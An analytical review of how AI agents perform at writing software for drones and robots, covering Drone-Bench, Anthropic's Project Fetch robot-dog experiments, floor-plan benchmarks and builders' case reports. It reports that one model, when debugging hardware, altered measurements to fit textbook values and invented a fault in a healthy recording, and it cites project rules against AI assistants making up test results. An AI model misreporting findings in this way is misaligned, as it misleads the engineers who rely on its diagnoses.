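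The fault began in Reconstruct, where Fable 5 produced an inaccurate model of the office. The obstacle map that its software cut from this model therefore had an opening where the building had a solid wall. Localize then had to place the drone on this map by matching the camera's view to an old video frame, but even a perfect match is little help if the map around that position is wrong. Navigate used the map and an unreliable position to plan a path through the false opening. The planning was not necessarily at fault, and the route may even have been the shortest one on that map.

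Errors that are too small to do harm alone can also combine to cause a collision. Suppose a doorway is 90 centimetres wide and the drone is 30, which leaves 30 centimetres to spare on each side. If the map shows the doorway 20 centimetres too far to the left, or Localize is off by 20 centimetres, the drone can still get through with either error alone. If both errors push it the same way, it is 40 centimetres off and hits the frame. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic and Andon Labs report that errors from reconstruction compounded in the next two stages.

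Detect and Follow use only the photo, the video and the boxes, not the map, so software that couldn't find a door could still beat the baseline at following someone. The drone and the person were presumably already in the same room for that part of the test, since the drone couldn't have reached the person from another room.

Before the crash, Fable 5 had reached the baseline on Navigate in simulation, even though its own reconstructions were poor. The simulated sub-task therefore probably came with a much better map than the one Fable 5 had made. A pass on Navigate means that an agent can write a program that flies well with a good map, whereas in the real flight the program had to fly well with Fable 5's own map.

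Anthropic and Andon Labs saw the failure as a warning about how close the models were to completing the full mission. They argued that only reconstruction was missing, and that the mission would suddenly come within reach once a model could do it. Someone who watched only complete flights would see years of failure and then an abrupt success, while the separate scores show the gradual progress leading up to it.

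### Is the five-step design too rigid?

When Andon Labs announced the benchmark, one reader, who admitted to knowing nothing about the field, asked whether anyone should build a drone this way. A person looking for somebody in a room starts walking, looks around, avoids the furniture and forms a picture of the place along the way, without surveying the whole building first.

The developers replied that the alternative was step-by-step piloting, which they had already ruled out as too slow and too hard for the models.

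This answers only part of the objection. A third option is for the agent to write conventional software that maps the office while the drone is flying. The warehouse drone of Mohta and colleagues worked in roughly this way in 2017, without a language model to slow it down. Such software might also have coped better with the false doorway. As the drone approached, its camera would have recorded more pictures of a wall, and the software could have used them to correct the map. In the fixed design, the map comes from old videos, and the drone's own observations are used mainly to locate it.

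The fixed design also makes the agent's job easier in one way, because Andon Labs, like Holder, divided up the work before the agent started. Passing Drone-Bench is impressive, but it only requires an agent to fill in a design that people drew up, not to design the system itself.

The five steps are very useful to the evaluators, though. If Drone-Bench had scored only complete missions, all 15 models would have got zero, and GPT-4o would have looked as capable as Fable 5. A good compromise might be to keep the five scores and add a second version of the test, in which the agent gets the drone, the photo and the mission and can organise the work in any way.

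### September 2026: GPT-6 Astra passes all five

NBC News reported in August that no model had completed the whole task. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and on 21 September Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench. It had beaten the baseline on each of the five sub-tasks, including Reconstruct, in at least one attempt, and a demonstration showed it flying the mission.

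Bloj compares Astra with a human "operator" who has AI help, which could wrongly suggest that the person was piloting a drone. The people behind the baseline were writing software with coding agents, and Astra wrote better software. Their coding agents predated Astra, so the same team would probably set a higher baseline with today's tools. Bloj also says Andon Labs has been testing models on these tasks since May 2024, but the benchmark only appeared in 2026. The May 2024 date is probably the release date of GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison.

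The difference between writing software and piloting is particularly large for Astra. According to Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the model is unusually good at controlling robots directly, but it has to pause for seconds at a time to work out the next movement. A person walking at a normal 1.4 metres a second covers more than 4 metres during a three-second pause, which is enough to disappear round a corner in an office. A program that Astra has written in advance runs without these pauses.

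Williams also offers a clue to why performance on Reconstruct improved. The 3D models stood out among the demonstrations that OpenAI published with the release, and they included a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. Building a transmission in a design program differs from reconstructing an office from video, but both require keeping track of how a lot of parts fit together in space. The same changes probably improved both.

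Anthropic and Andon Labs had therefore been right that one missing piece was holding back the full mission. The results gave less support to their argument about gradual progress, because the best score on Reconstruct rose from under half of the baseline to above it between one round of testing and the next. Splitting the mission into parts helped the evaluators locate the last obstacle but gave them little idea of how soon a model would get past it.

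### What Astra's result leaves uncertain

Astra beat the baseline on each of the five sub-tasks in at least one attempt. This best-of-k result shows that Astra can do each sub-task, but not how often it succeeds. The five successes may also have come from five different runs, so it is possible that no single run produced a complete set of good programs. If the six-month gap between best and average performance still held, a typical run by a leading model would match the baseline on all five sub-tasks in about March 2027. This is a rough guess from one observed gap. Models are improving fast, and Astra may be more consistent than its predecessors.

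The demonstration flight is better evidence in one respect, because a mission can't succeed unless the map, the position estimate and the route all work at the same time, which is where Fable 5's software failed. But one successful flight can't show how often missions would fail, and people tend to repeat a demonstration until it works. To measure the failure rate, the evaluators would need to fly a fixed number of missions with programs from several separate runs and count every result, including crashes.

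They would also need to record what people did. OODA Loop's account of the August story describes the drone as flying "hands- and (mostly) human-free", and "mostly" could cover a lot of human help. Filming the office and supplying the photo are set-up tasks that any user would have to do. Moving a stuck drone back into the corridor or restarting a crashed program would be an intervention, and even one intervention could turn a failed mission into a successful one.

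### Separate evidence from apartment photographs

Reconstruct was the last sub-task that agents solved, so a second measure of the same sort of skill is useful. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, gives an agent about 20 photographs of the inside of an apartment and asks it to draw the floor plan. The agent does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes to use on later ones.

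The score depends mostly on which rooms connect to which. Half of it is the Jaccard similarity, a standard measure of overlap:

J = connections in both plans ÷ connections in either plan

If an apartment has a hall with doors to four rooms, an agent that draws those four doors correctly but adds a fifth between the kitchen and the bedroom gets J = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The fifth door is the same kind of mistake as Fable 5's doorway. The rest of the score comes from simpler comparisons, such as the number of rooms and the number of doors in each. Andon Labs then rescales the total so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect plan gets 1.

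| Who drew the plans | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.245 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.336 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.386 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People | 0.586 |

When the benchmark came out, GPT-5.5 was among the three best models. By late October, Gemini 4 Carbon had matched the human score, and the best score had been rising by about 0.04 a month. The exact tie is a coincidence, since people drew only 12 of the 50 apartments and a different 12 could easily have changed their score, but the improvement is still large. Nearly all the models counted the rooms correctly about 90% of the time, and the better ones scored higher by working out how the rooms connected.

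Astra's success on Reconstruct is more believable because it also beat Fable 5 here, on a different task with different pictures. But other models can probably pass Reconstruct too, or will soon, since Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon both scored higher than Astra on this test.

The two tests differ in ways that matter for a drone. In Blueprint-Bench 2 the model draws the plan itself, whereas in Reconstruct the main product is a 3D model from which software can extract a map. Blueprint-Bench 2 is also scored more leniently. Room sizes only need to be correct relative to each other, and mirroring or rotating a plan doesn't change its score, even though a drone following a mirrored map would turn the wrong way.

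### One office, slow flight, few people

Anthropic and Andon Labs acknowledge that they tested the drones under fairly easy conditions. The drones flew slowly, the test used a single office floor plan with a limited number of people, and nobody tried it outdoors in a large crowd. They consider the results real evidence of where the models are heading, but say it would take more varied and realistic experiments to judge whether such a system would work in practice.

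Slow flight hides some of the hardest problems. A position that arrives a fifth of a second late is off by 10 centimetres at half a metre per second, but by a metre at 5 metres per second, when the camera's images also start to blur. The small number of people makes Detect easier, because two similar faces that a detector might confuse will rarely appear in a quiet office. In a crowd, similar faces would appear constantly, and other people would keep walking between the drone and its target.

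The mission also relies on video that somebody has to film inside the building before the drone can do anything. A company that wants a drone to patrol its own warehouse can easily film it, but a rescue team at a collapsed building has no such video. Drone-Bench provides no evidence about flying into places that nobody has filmed.

The single floor plan is probably the easiest limitation to remove, and the results could depend heavily on it. An agent that has studied videos of one office can write software that works in that office but fails in another. Fable 5's clever estimate of the camera angle worked because the simulated corridor had a tiled floor with visible grout. Running the same 15 models in an office with a plain carpet would be a simple way to find out how much of their success depended on the building.

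## The same robot tasks done by people, by people with AI, and by AI alone

Drone-Bench compares AI agents with a human team that already had AI help, so it can't show how much that help contributed. Anthropic's Project Fetch comes closer to comparing people without AI, people with AI, and AI alone. In August 2025, one team programmed a robot dog with Claude and another did so without it. In 2026, a newer Claude model did most of the same tasks without a team.

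### What a robot dog has in common with a drone

The robot was a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that anyone can buy. Programming it involves much of the same work as programming a drone. The builder has to connect a laptop to the robot, get camera pictures and distance readings from its lidar (a laser scanner), recognise an object in the pictures, keep track of the robot's position and write a program that sends movement commands. The quadcopter in the office building needs nearly all of that. In both cases, ready-made software handles the hardest physics. The participants in Project Fetch never had to program the robot's legs, just as someone using PX4 doesn't have to work out propeller speeds.

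In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models without that ready-made software. Controlling a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands a second, but a language model manages only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds when it answers without reasoning first. Models did better when they wrote a Python controller and let it run by itself, but even the best models were only shown to balance a simulated Go2 for nearly two seconds. Project Fetch didn't include this kind of work, so it provides no evidence about the nested control loops in Holder's tasks.

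A robot dog that receives no commands can stand still, but a drone has to keep producing thrust to stay in the air. A drone also moves in three dimensions, tilts whenever it accelerates and usually goes faster.

The biggest practical difference between a robot dog and a drone is how much harm a mistake can do. During the 2025 experiment, the team with Claude told its dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, and didn't notice that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. Grabbing a quadcopter with spinning propellers is dangerous, and one that loses power in the air will fall. An agent that learns by trial and error can therefore safely make many more mistakes with a dog.

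### The 2025 experiment

Anthropic titled its follow-up "Phase two", but the original experiment already had three phases, including a Phase Two. Below, "the 2025 experiment" means the original, "the 2026 experiment" means the follow-up, and "stages" means the three parts of the original.

The 2025 experiment had eight participants, all researchers or engineers at Anthropic. None had much experience with robots, although a couple had entered Lego robotics competitions in high school. Anthropic randomly assigned four to work with Claude and four to work with only the internet and each other. Each team had one day to make its robot dog bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass.

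In the first stage, they used the manufacturer's hand-held controller to get a feel for the robot dog. In the second, they had to connect their own computers to the dog, read its sensors, write a program to drive it, and use that program to fetch the ball. In the third, the dog had to find and fetch the ball by itself.

The table lists the eight tasks and also shows how Claude Opus 4.7 did in the 2026 experiment.

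| Task | People without Claude | People with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ball with the manufacturer's controller | Done | Done | Left out |
| Connect to the camera | Done | Done | Done |
| Connect to the lidar | Done | Done | Done |
| Write a program for driving the dog | Done | Done | Done |
| Fetch the ball using that program | Done | Done | Left out |
| Track the dog's position | Done | Done | Done |
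| Detect the ball | Failed | Done | Done |
| Fetch the ball autonomously | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Completion time is more informative than the number of tasks completed, because either team could do most of the tasks eventually. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. By the end of the day, that team's robot dog could find the ball, walk up to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back.

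### Claude saved time on connecting

Both teams completed four of the programming tasks: the camera connection, the lidar connection, the driving program and the position tracking. These took 361 minutes in total without Claude and 181 minutes with it. The team without Claude was faster at the driving program and the position tracking, so the team with Claude must have saved more than three hours on the two connections.

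There are several ways to connect to this robot, and much of the online information about them is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the false claims, gave up on the easiest method too early and still had no connection by lunch. The organisers eventually gave them a hint, which probably made Claude's advantage look smaller than it was. One member of that team then kept working on the lidar until near the end of the day while the others moved on. The team with Claude worked through the possible methods faster and didn't believe the false claims.

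How much of this applies to drones depends on the drone. PX4 and ArduPilot both use MAVLink, a well-documented standard, so connecting to a drone that runs either is probably easier than connecting to the dog. Connecting to a cheap consumer drone with an undocumented interface could be just as hard.

Connecting to hardware may also get easier for everyone. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI models to connect to laboratory and factory equipment. It works with any company's models, but only a handful of firms had access to it in August 2026. If standards like this spread, a repeat of the 2025 experiment might find that AI helps less, even with a much better model, because connecting to the hardware, where Claude helped most, would be easy for both teams.

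### More code, and some distractions

The team without Claude was faster on two tasks, but the times overstate its advantage because they don't measure how easy the programs were to use. That team's driving program showed the operator an occasional still image. The other team's program took longer to write but streamed live video from the dog's point of view, which made it a lot easier to use.

On position tracking, the team with Claude had nearly finished at about the same time as its rivals, but the coordinates on its plot were flipped. This needed only a small fix, but the team switched to a completely different approach that another member had been trying. When that failed, the team went back and fixed the original bug.

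The team with Claude wrote 10,309 lines of code and the team without it wrote 1,136. Some of the extra lines went into side projects, including a controller that let people tell the robot dog in plain English to walk backward or do push-ups. Claude made it easy to try several ideas at once, but also to get distracted. The team may also have understood less because it used Claude. Members of both teams guessed that the people without Claude would do better on a quiz about the robot's software library.

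One mistake by the team with Claude would carry over directly to a drone that has to recognise a person. The team had a green ball and trained its detector to look for green balls. This worked well in tests until somebody put the ball on green artificial grass, where the robot dog had trouble seeing it. The people on the team had chosen that goal, not Claude, and an agent working alone would face the same choice.

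### The 2026 experiment

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.1 before the 2025 experiment, the model clearly couldn't do the tasks by itself. It got stuck connecting to the robot, as the team without Claude later did. In the experiment, the same model helped a team finish in half the time.

Anthropic published its follow-up in June 2026, with the newer Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. The model ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at maximum reasoning effort, and did the whole set of tasks three times. Anthropic left out the two ball-fetching tasks that need a person at the controls, but confirmed that Opus 4.7's driving program worked.

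| | People without Claude | People with Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.7 alone, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 min | 181 min | 9 min 35 s |
| Those four plus ball detection | Did not finish | 264 min | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four shared tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 38 times as fast as the team without Claude and 19 times as fast as the team with Claude. It was at least ten times faster on each task that either team completed. Ball detection took the team with Claude 83 minutes, based on the difference between its two totals, and took Opus 4.7 about two and a half minutes.

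Much of Opus 4.7's code worked the first time, and it quickly settled on the best way to connect to the sensors. It made at least one poor choice, an outdated program for recognising objects, but worked around the problem. This choice is probably why one of the three attempts at ball detection took much longer than the others. Otherwise the times hardly varied.

Opus 4.7 wasn't Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Anthropic had also tried Claude Mythos Preview, but left it out because the experiment's set-up and the way the company was running that model would have made the comparison unfair. Anthropic hadn't made any special effort to improve its models at robotics, so the progress came from general improvements.

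The difference in code volume is harder to interpret. Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude and did at least as well. Newer models may write more concise code. But the 2025 team also had four people pursuing separate ideas, each with their own copy of Claude, and four people using Opus 4.7 in the same way might well have produced another ten thousand lines.

### How far to trust the comparison between the teams

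The 2025 experiment had one team per condition. Eight people took part, but teammates affect each other's results, so the effective sample size is closer to two than to eight. Suppose two of the eight were much better programmers than the rest. Random assignment would put both on the same team 43% of the time, because after the first is placed, three of the seven remaining places are on that team. That alone could produce a large gap in favor of either team.

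Luck had an obvious effect in the first stage. The team with Claude was faster at driving the dog by hand, although it didn't use Claude for this. It happened to get the only standalone controller, while the other team had to download a phone app. The team without Claude then lost hours to a single wrong belief about how to connect, and a different four people might not have made that mistake.

The participants were also unusual in that they all used Claude every day at work. Those who had to work without it said this felt strange, and some said their coding skills had become less sharp. This lowers the result for people without AI, while long practice with Claude raises the result for people with it. Anthropic expects a smaller gap among people who are less used to AI, so "half the time" is a rough guess for a hobbyist who has never used a coding agent.

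### How far to trust the comparison with the agent

Luck is much less likely to explain the gap between Opus 4.7 and the teams. A somewhat better team might have finished in two hours instead of three, but hardly in ten minutes. Three trials are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but they show that the agent can do these five tasks quickly.

Much of the factor of 19 comes from reading and typing speed, so it should not be read as a measure of engineering skill. The people had to read about an unfamiliar machine, agree on a plan and type. The team without Claude asked 44% more questions than the other team, and spent some of its time in conversation. A company that wants to know how long a job takes should count all of this time, because human teams do need it. But one engineer who had programmed a Go2 before would be much faster, and might connect to it in a few minutes.

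The human total may also be a little too high. One person was still working on the lidar after the rest of the team had moved on to later tasks, so adding the task times could count some minutes twice. Even if the true total were half as large, Opus 4.7 would still be far ahead.

The agent had some help as well. A researcher plugged the laptop into the dog, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. None of this is engineering, but some of it could have mattered. The cable may have pointed the agent toward the right kind of connection, a choice over which one of the human teams had lost a morning. The approvals between tasks also meant that the agent didn't have to decide entirely by itself when a task was finished, which Wei and colleagues found agents often get wrong. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researcher ever refused a command.

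The largest gap in the comparison is that nobody tested people working with Opus 4.7. The team with Claude used a weaker model, and Opus 4.7 worked alone, so the experiments can't show whether people would have slowed Opus 4.7 down or helped it.

METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), shows how to fill part of this gap. In its pilot, everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Repeating this design with a robot, and adding some runs by each model alone, would separate the effect of a better model from the effect of removing the people. My guess is that people would only slow down the work of connecting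 to the sensors, which takes Opus 4.7 a few minutes at most, but could still help with the ball.

### The ball

Opus 4.7 could not write a program that brought the ball back. Like the 2025 team with Claude, it got the dog behind the ball and in position to knock it toward the fake grass, but the pushes were poorly controlled.

People managed this with a hand-held controller after some practice. They nudged the ball, saw it roll to one side, walked the dog around it and nudged it again. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the result of each action guides the next. The runaway dog was under the opposite, open-loop control, because its program ran a five-second command without checking what was in front of the dog.

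A ball makes the loop difficult because small errors grow. If the dog pushes it 10 degrees off the correct line, it will be about half a metre off course after three metres (3 × tan 10° = 0.53). The ball also keeps rolling after the push, so the program has to aim for where it will be.

A lack of practice is a more plausible explanation for the failure than slow thinking, since a finished program runs without waiting for the model. On simple simulated control tasks, Berman and colleagues found that most newer Claude models were hardly better than older ones at the first attempt but did better on later attempts, once they had seen what went wrong. Each attempt with a real ball takes time, and somebody may have to put the ball back.

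An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, so the robot was capable of the task. Anthropic thinks models of Opus 4.7's generation could very likely write such a program too, with more time and a better harness.

This failure has limited relevance to drones. Following a person is also closed-loop control, but the drone doesn't have to push the person anywhere, and Fable 5's software followed people better than the Drone-Bench baseline did. Holding a drone's position in gusty wind would be a closer match for the rolling ball, but the autopilot does most of the correcting in that case.

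The failure is probably out of date as well. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on a test in which a physical two-armed robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each. Its programs ran without live guidance from the model and succeeded 92% of the time. The team developed the programs "with" Opus 5.5, which could include a good deal of human engineering, and a robot arm doesn't have to chase anything across a floor. But that success rate in handling objects is still well beyond what Opus 4.7 managed with the ball.

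Changing the surroundings between practice and scoring makes this kind of test harder. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model got five practice episodes per task, could keep only its own notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This design would expose mistakes such as the green-ball detector, which worked until the background changed.

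### From helping people to working alone

After the 2025 experiment, Anthropic predicted that models would soon do alone the tasks they could then only help people with, because "uplift often precedes autonomy". Its 2026 report describes a progression in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work. Anthropic says it has seen the same pattern in cybersecurity.

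For five tasks, the start and the end of this sequence are well established. Opus 4.1 helped a team but couldn't even connect to the robot alone, and within ten months Opus 4.7 completed all five tasks without a team. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the gap between the two human teams, which is the least reliable number in the study.

The middle step is more of an impression, because neither experiment had a group in which the model led and people assisted it. It is also unclear whether the sequence is a general rule. Anthropic's examples are areas where models did become capable of working alone, and an area where models had only helped people for years would be less likely to get a follow-up report. A large uplift today is a reason to test the agent alone soon, but it can't replace that test.

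The results suggest that a current agent could connect to the office quadcopter's camera, set up a detector and write a basic steering program in minutes. They provide much less evidence about whether the drone would reach the far room. Of the six programming tasks that Opus 4.7 attempted, it failed only autonomous fetching, which was also the only one that needed all the parts to work together. Fable 5 had much the same trouble when its software had to fly the whole Drone-Bench mission.

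## Reports of AI-written software on real drones

Project Fetch timed people and models on the same fixed tasks. Most people who build a drone with an AI model instead pick a project, keep going until something works and then write about it. The results are case reports, each with one builder, one machine and no control group. They can't show what would have happened without the AI, but they cover getting software to run on an actual aircraft, which the tests so far mostly left out.

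### A control station that flies on the drone

The most detailed case comes from Burke, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, who in 2025 got AI models to write a complete ground control station. Pilots use this program to watch a drone on a map and send it commands like "take off" or "fly here". It normally runs on a laptop, but Burke's version was a website that ran on a tiny computer mounted on the drone. The computer created its own Wi-Fi hotspot, and the pilot could log in from any browser.

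This software contains few of the layers a drone needs to fly itself, although Burke's title calls it "a robot's brain". When the pilot clicks on the map, the website sends a MAVLink command to ArduPilot, existing human-written software that flies the drone. The new code doesn't recognise objects or plan a way round them. Burke acknowledges this, and thought a full autonomy system was probably too big for the models of the time.

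The work went through four stages:

| Stage | AI tools | Human hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude in a web browser | 16 | The website loaded but wasn't good enough to fly |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 in a web browser | 30 | A first test flight, with the drone's position on the map not updating |
| 3 | Cursor, a code editor with AI built in | 30 | The first fully successful flight |
| 4 | Windsurf, a rival editor | 38 | Take-off failed in version 1.8; version 2.0 worked |

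Burke rounds the total to about 100 hours, although the stages add up to 114. The first prompt was for a program that would make the drone take off and hover at 50 feet. Later prompts added a button, a map and the ability to click on a destination. After the first few prompts, Claude offered extra features, including a geofence (a boundary the drone may not cross). The models also chose how to structure the program, and Burke, who had built a similar system before, would have made the same choice.

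When something broke, Burke pasted the error message into the model and asked for a fix instead of reading through the code to look for bugs. The second stage took five conversations of about 25 prompts each, and most of the prompts reported bugs. If one model kept failing at the same thing, Burke sometimes tried another.

### More code than a model could keep in view

The amount of text a model can take into account at once, its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude's window was 200,000 tokens, and the first stage ended when the conversation reached its maximum length. Gemini 2.5 had a window of a million tokens, but Burke found that it lost track of the early parts after about 500,000.

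The finished program had about 10,000 lines, or roughly 100,000 tokens by Burke's estimate of ten per line, which would have fit in either window. But old versions and error messages also filled the conversations, and models get worse at using a window well before it is full. Burke cites a benchmark on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 29% to 3% as the context grew from 32,000 tokens to 256,000.

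The models handled small changes, such as the colour of a button, but had trouble with changes that affected several files. When Burke wanted to let the pilot type in the drone's network address, a seemingly simple feature, they failed to track how a change in one file affected the others. Burke then asked them to split the code into smaller files, which at first caused many new bugs. In the last two stages, the models wrote or rewrote about 49,000 lines of code to end up with 10,000.

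Burke used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and a version of ChatGPT. These models are all old now, so the 10,000-line figure doesn't indicate how much code a current agent can handle.

### The flight, and a factor of twenty

In the final test, the pilot used only the website to start the motors, take off, fly to a point on the map and return. The drone weighed less than 250 grams and flew over a large field with no one around. Burke kept a conventional remote control ready as a backup, but didn't need it in the last flights. The paper describes the flights as "flawless, with a few bugs". On one flight the map didn't follow the drone, and on another the drone ignored the command to take off.

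Burke compares the 100 hours with about 2,000 for Cloudstation, a very similar system that the same laboratory had developed by hand over four years, and concludes that AI cut the work by a factor of about 20. The 2,000 hours are an estimate from course credits. Burke counts 9 hours a week for each student, or 90 in a ten-week quarter:

- Six undergraduates for two quarters: 1,080 hours
- Three graduate students for two quarters: 540 hours
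- One graduate student for two quarters: 180 hours
- Burke, for one or two weeks: up to about 80 hours

That makes about 1,880 hours. Divided by the 114 hours in the table, it gives a factor of 16 or 17.

Who did the work affects the comparison more than the arithmetic does. Students, who were presumably still learning, did most of the work on Cloudstation, while Burke began the second project knowing exactly what such a system has to do. Cloudstation also had a login system and a database meant for future swarms, which the new program lacked. If Burke had rewritten Cloudstation by hand, the second version would surely have taken far less than 1,880 hours. AI very likely saved a lot of time, but the comparison can't show how much. On the other hand, Burke spent well over half of the 100 hours waiting for the models to reply, so faster models would have reduced the total.

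### DeCamp's first hover

*Autonomous Drone Buildout* describes DeCamp's 2026 project with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. DeCamp first got the software to fly a simulated drone, then added missions and vision. The third instalment covers a week and a half of moving to real hardware: a half-metre quadcopter frame, a flight controller running PX4, a GPS receiver, a telemetry radio and an ordinary remote control.

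A program called droneserver passes requests from a language model to PX4. Burke had already published a free program with the same name and purpose (*MAVLink MCP Server*), so Codex may have had much existing code to start from.

For the first attempt to fly, DeCamp screwed on the propellers, carried the drone into the backyard and started the motors. When DeCamp raised the throttle, two propellers flew off and the drone tipped over with the other two still spinning. The kill switch on the remote control was misconfigured and did nothing, so DeCamp had to run over and pull out the battery.

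After that, DeCamp set conditions for the next flight. The software had to receive real data from the drone over the radio. The switches for starting, stopping and returning had to work, and PX4 had to prevent flight without good GPS and a valid home position. The drone also had to look stable with its propellers on as the throttle rose. For the first radio test, the software could read data from the drone but not command it.

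The drone eventually hovered after another round of diagnosis and a corrected retest. DeCamp allowed only a tiny hover within "a narrow manual envelope", which suggests that a person flew it by remote control. The hover is good evidence that DeCamp had assembled a working drone, but much weaker evidence that software written with Codex could fly one.

### Faults that a simulator doesn't have

DeCamp traced the hover problem to the conventions for matching propellers to motors. Two of a quadcopter's motors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise, and each needs a propeller of the matching shape. On many frames, the threads are also cut so that the right motor tightens the propeller as it turns and the wrong one unscrews it, which may be why exactly two came off. Simulated flights would not have exposed the mistake, because simulated propellers don't have threads.

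Another difference is that the flight software and the autopilot can exchange messages inside one computer in a simulation, whereas DeCamp's communicated over a radio link. The link ran at 57,600 bits a second, or about 5.8 kilobytes a second, which is plenty for position and battery readings, but a single 100-kilobyte photograph would take 17 seconds. Software that relies on a steady supply of camera images over the same link would fail on the real drone.

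A drone that loses contact usually flies back to its home position. A simulator supplies the correct position at once, but a real GPS receiver needs time to get a good fix, and a drone that takes off before then could return to the wrong place.

Commands can also have unexpected effects. A tool in Burke's droneserver that was supposed to pause a mission caused a drone to fall from 25 metres to the ground during flight testing, and Burke withdrew the tool in November 2025. The title of the crash report mentions Loiter, a flight mode in which ArduPilot holds position but takes its rate of climb from the pilot's throttle stick. A likely cause is that the stick was at the bottom, which makes the drone descend in this mode.

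Faults like these have little to do with who writes the code. Jim Steele's guest post (2026) for Bitcraze, which makes the palm-sized Crazyflie drone, describes moving a coordination program called Tapestry OS onto three Crazyflies. Positioning took the longest. The drones locate themselves with light beams that sweep the room, and the software had to reject false beams caused by reflections. Steele also found two bugs in an existing driver for the connection between chips. In Project Pilot, too, Anthropic and Andon Labs found only in a real flight that Fable 5's software would steer into a wall.

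### Can an agent find such faults itself?

*vibe debugging hardware* (2026) tested a model on evidence that the author already understood. The model received a recording of the signals sent to a drone's motor, the raw contents of a chip's memory registers and part of a flight log, and was asked what was wrong.

Given the signal format, the model decoded the recording well, checked it for errors and pointed out where the timing had drifted. It also noticed from the registers that a clock inside the chip was switched off. But when a measurement disagreed with the textbook, the model sometimes "corrected" the measurement, even though on real hardware the disagreement may be the fault. It stuck to its first guess, and when the author asked what was wrong with a healthy recording, it invented a problem. Someone who didn't already know the answer could not have told the good diagnoses from the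 bad ones.

The author attributes the problem to the model only being able to look at old recordings, and proposes letting it operate the measuring instrument so it can test each guess with a new measurement.

Bitcraze's *Embedded development with AI agents* describes a similar arrangement. Its author was tired of copying logs back to the agent by hand, as Burke had done with error messages, and wrote a tool that let Claude Code load new software onto a Crazyflie, restart it, read its messages and change its settings. In one example, the author asked for a new reading of free memory. Claude Code wrote the code, loaded it over the radio and checked that the reading appeared. It got simple features largely right the first time and usually fixed the rest by itself.

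This case comes closest to an agent working alone, but the job was small and didn't require the drone to fly. A faulty memory reading does no damage, whereas an agent testing a new motor controller by trial and error could wreck the drone. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 2026) used recorded flights for a similar purpose. Claude mainly acted as the pilot in that project, but a log of every step also helped it improve its surrounding software.

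A contributor to ArduPilot took a more cautious approach with a driver for a new motion sensor. AI tools helped write the first version and later helped restructure and review it. The contributor then checked all the code by hand against the manufacturer's datasheet and tested it on a real flight controller. The contributor disclosed that the flight log came from a version before the final cleanup and that the final version had been tested only on the ground. ArduPilot's rules for AI assistants forbid them to make up test results or report tests that never happened.

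### Who did what

The same five questions can be put to each case.

| Case | Who specified the design? | Who found the faults? | Who fixed them? | Who handled the hardware? | Who decided it was safe to fly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke's control station | Burke chose the features, the models chose the structure | Burke, on the bench and in flight | The models, from Burke's bug reports | Burke | Burke |
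| DeCamp's quadcopter | DeCamp | DeCamp | DeCamp, for the hardware and switches | DeCamp | DeCamp |
| Bitcraze's memory reading | An engineer | Claude Code | Claude Code | An engineer, though Claude Code loaded the software | No flight needed |
| ArduPilot's sensor driver | The contributor | The contributor, with AI review | The contributor, with AI tools | The contributor | The contributor |

Burke's paper describes its system as "fully AI-generated", which is accurate for the code because models wrote every line. But the drone flew because of ArduPilot, which people wrote, and because Burke kept finding what didn't work.

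Another phrase from the paper, "minimal human input", is harder to defend. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of full-time work. The input was small compared with Cloudstation, but without it the models would never have learned that the map didn't update or that the drone had stayed on the ground. An evaluator counting interventions would find well over a hundred in the second stage alone.

Deciding what to build is also work, even when it produces no code. Bitcraze receives more and more AI-assisted contributions, many of them good, but asks people to discuss their approach first. Discussing how a change should fit into the whole system is often most of the job, and it is still needed when the program is already finished. Bitcraze's staff also test every contribution on a real drone before accepting it.

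### Why these reports don't add up to a success rate

Burke's project could count as one success toward T, the success rate of people working with AI. It can't be used to estimate A, the success rate of an agent working alone, because no model had to complete the project without Burke.

Even T can't be estimated, because nobody knows how many people tried. Suppose 100 hobbyists start a drone project with an AI agent, ten succeed, and only those ten write about it. Readers would see ten successes and no failures, when the true success rate was 10%. People do publish some failures, such as DeCamp's account of the flying propellers, but that account was part of a story that ended with the drone hovering.

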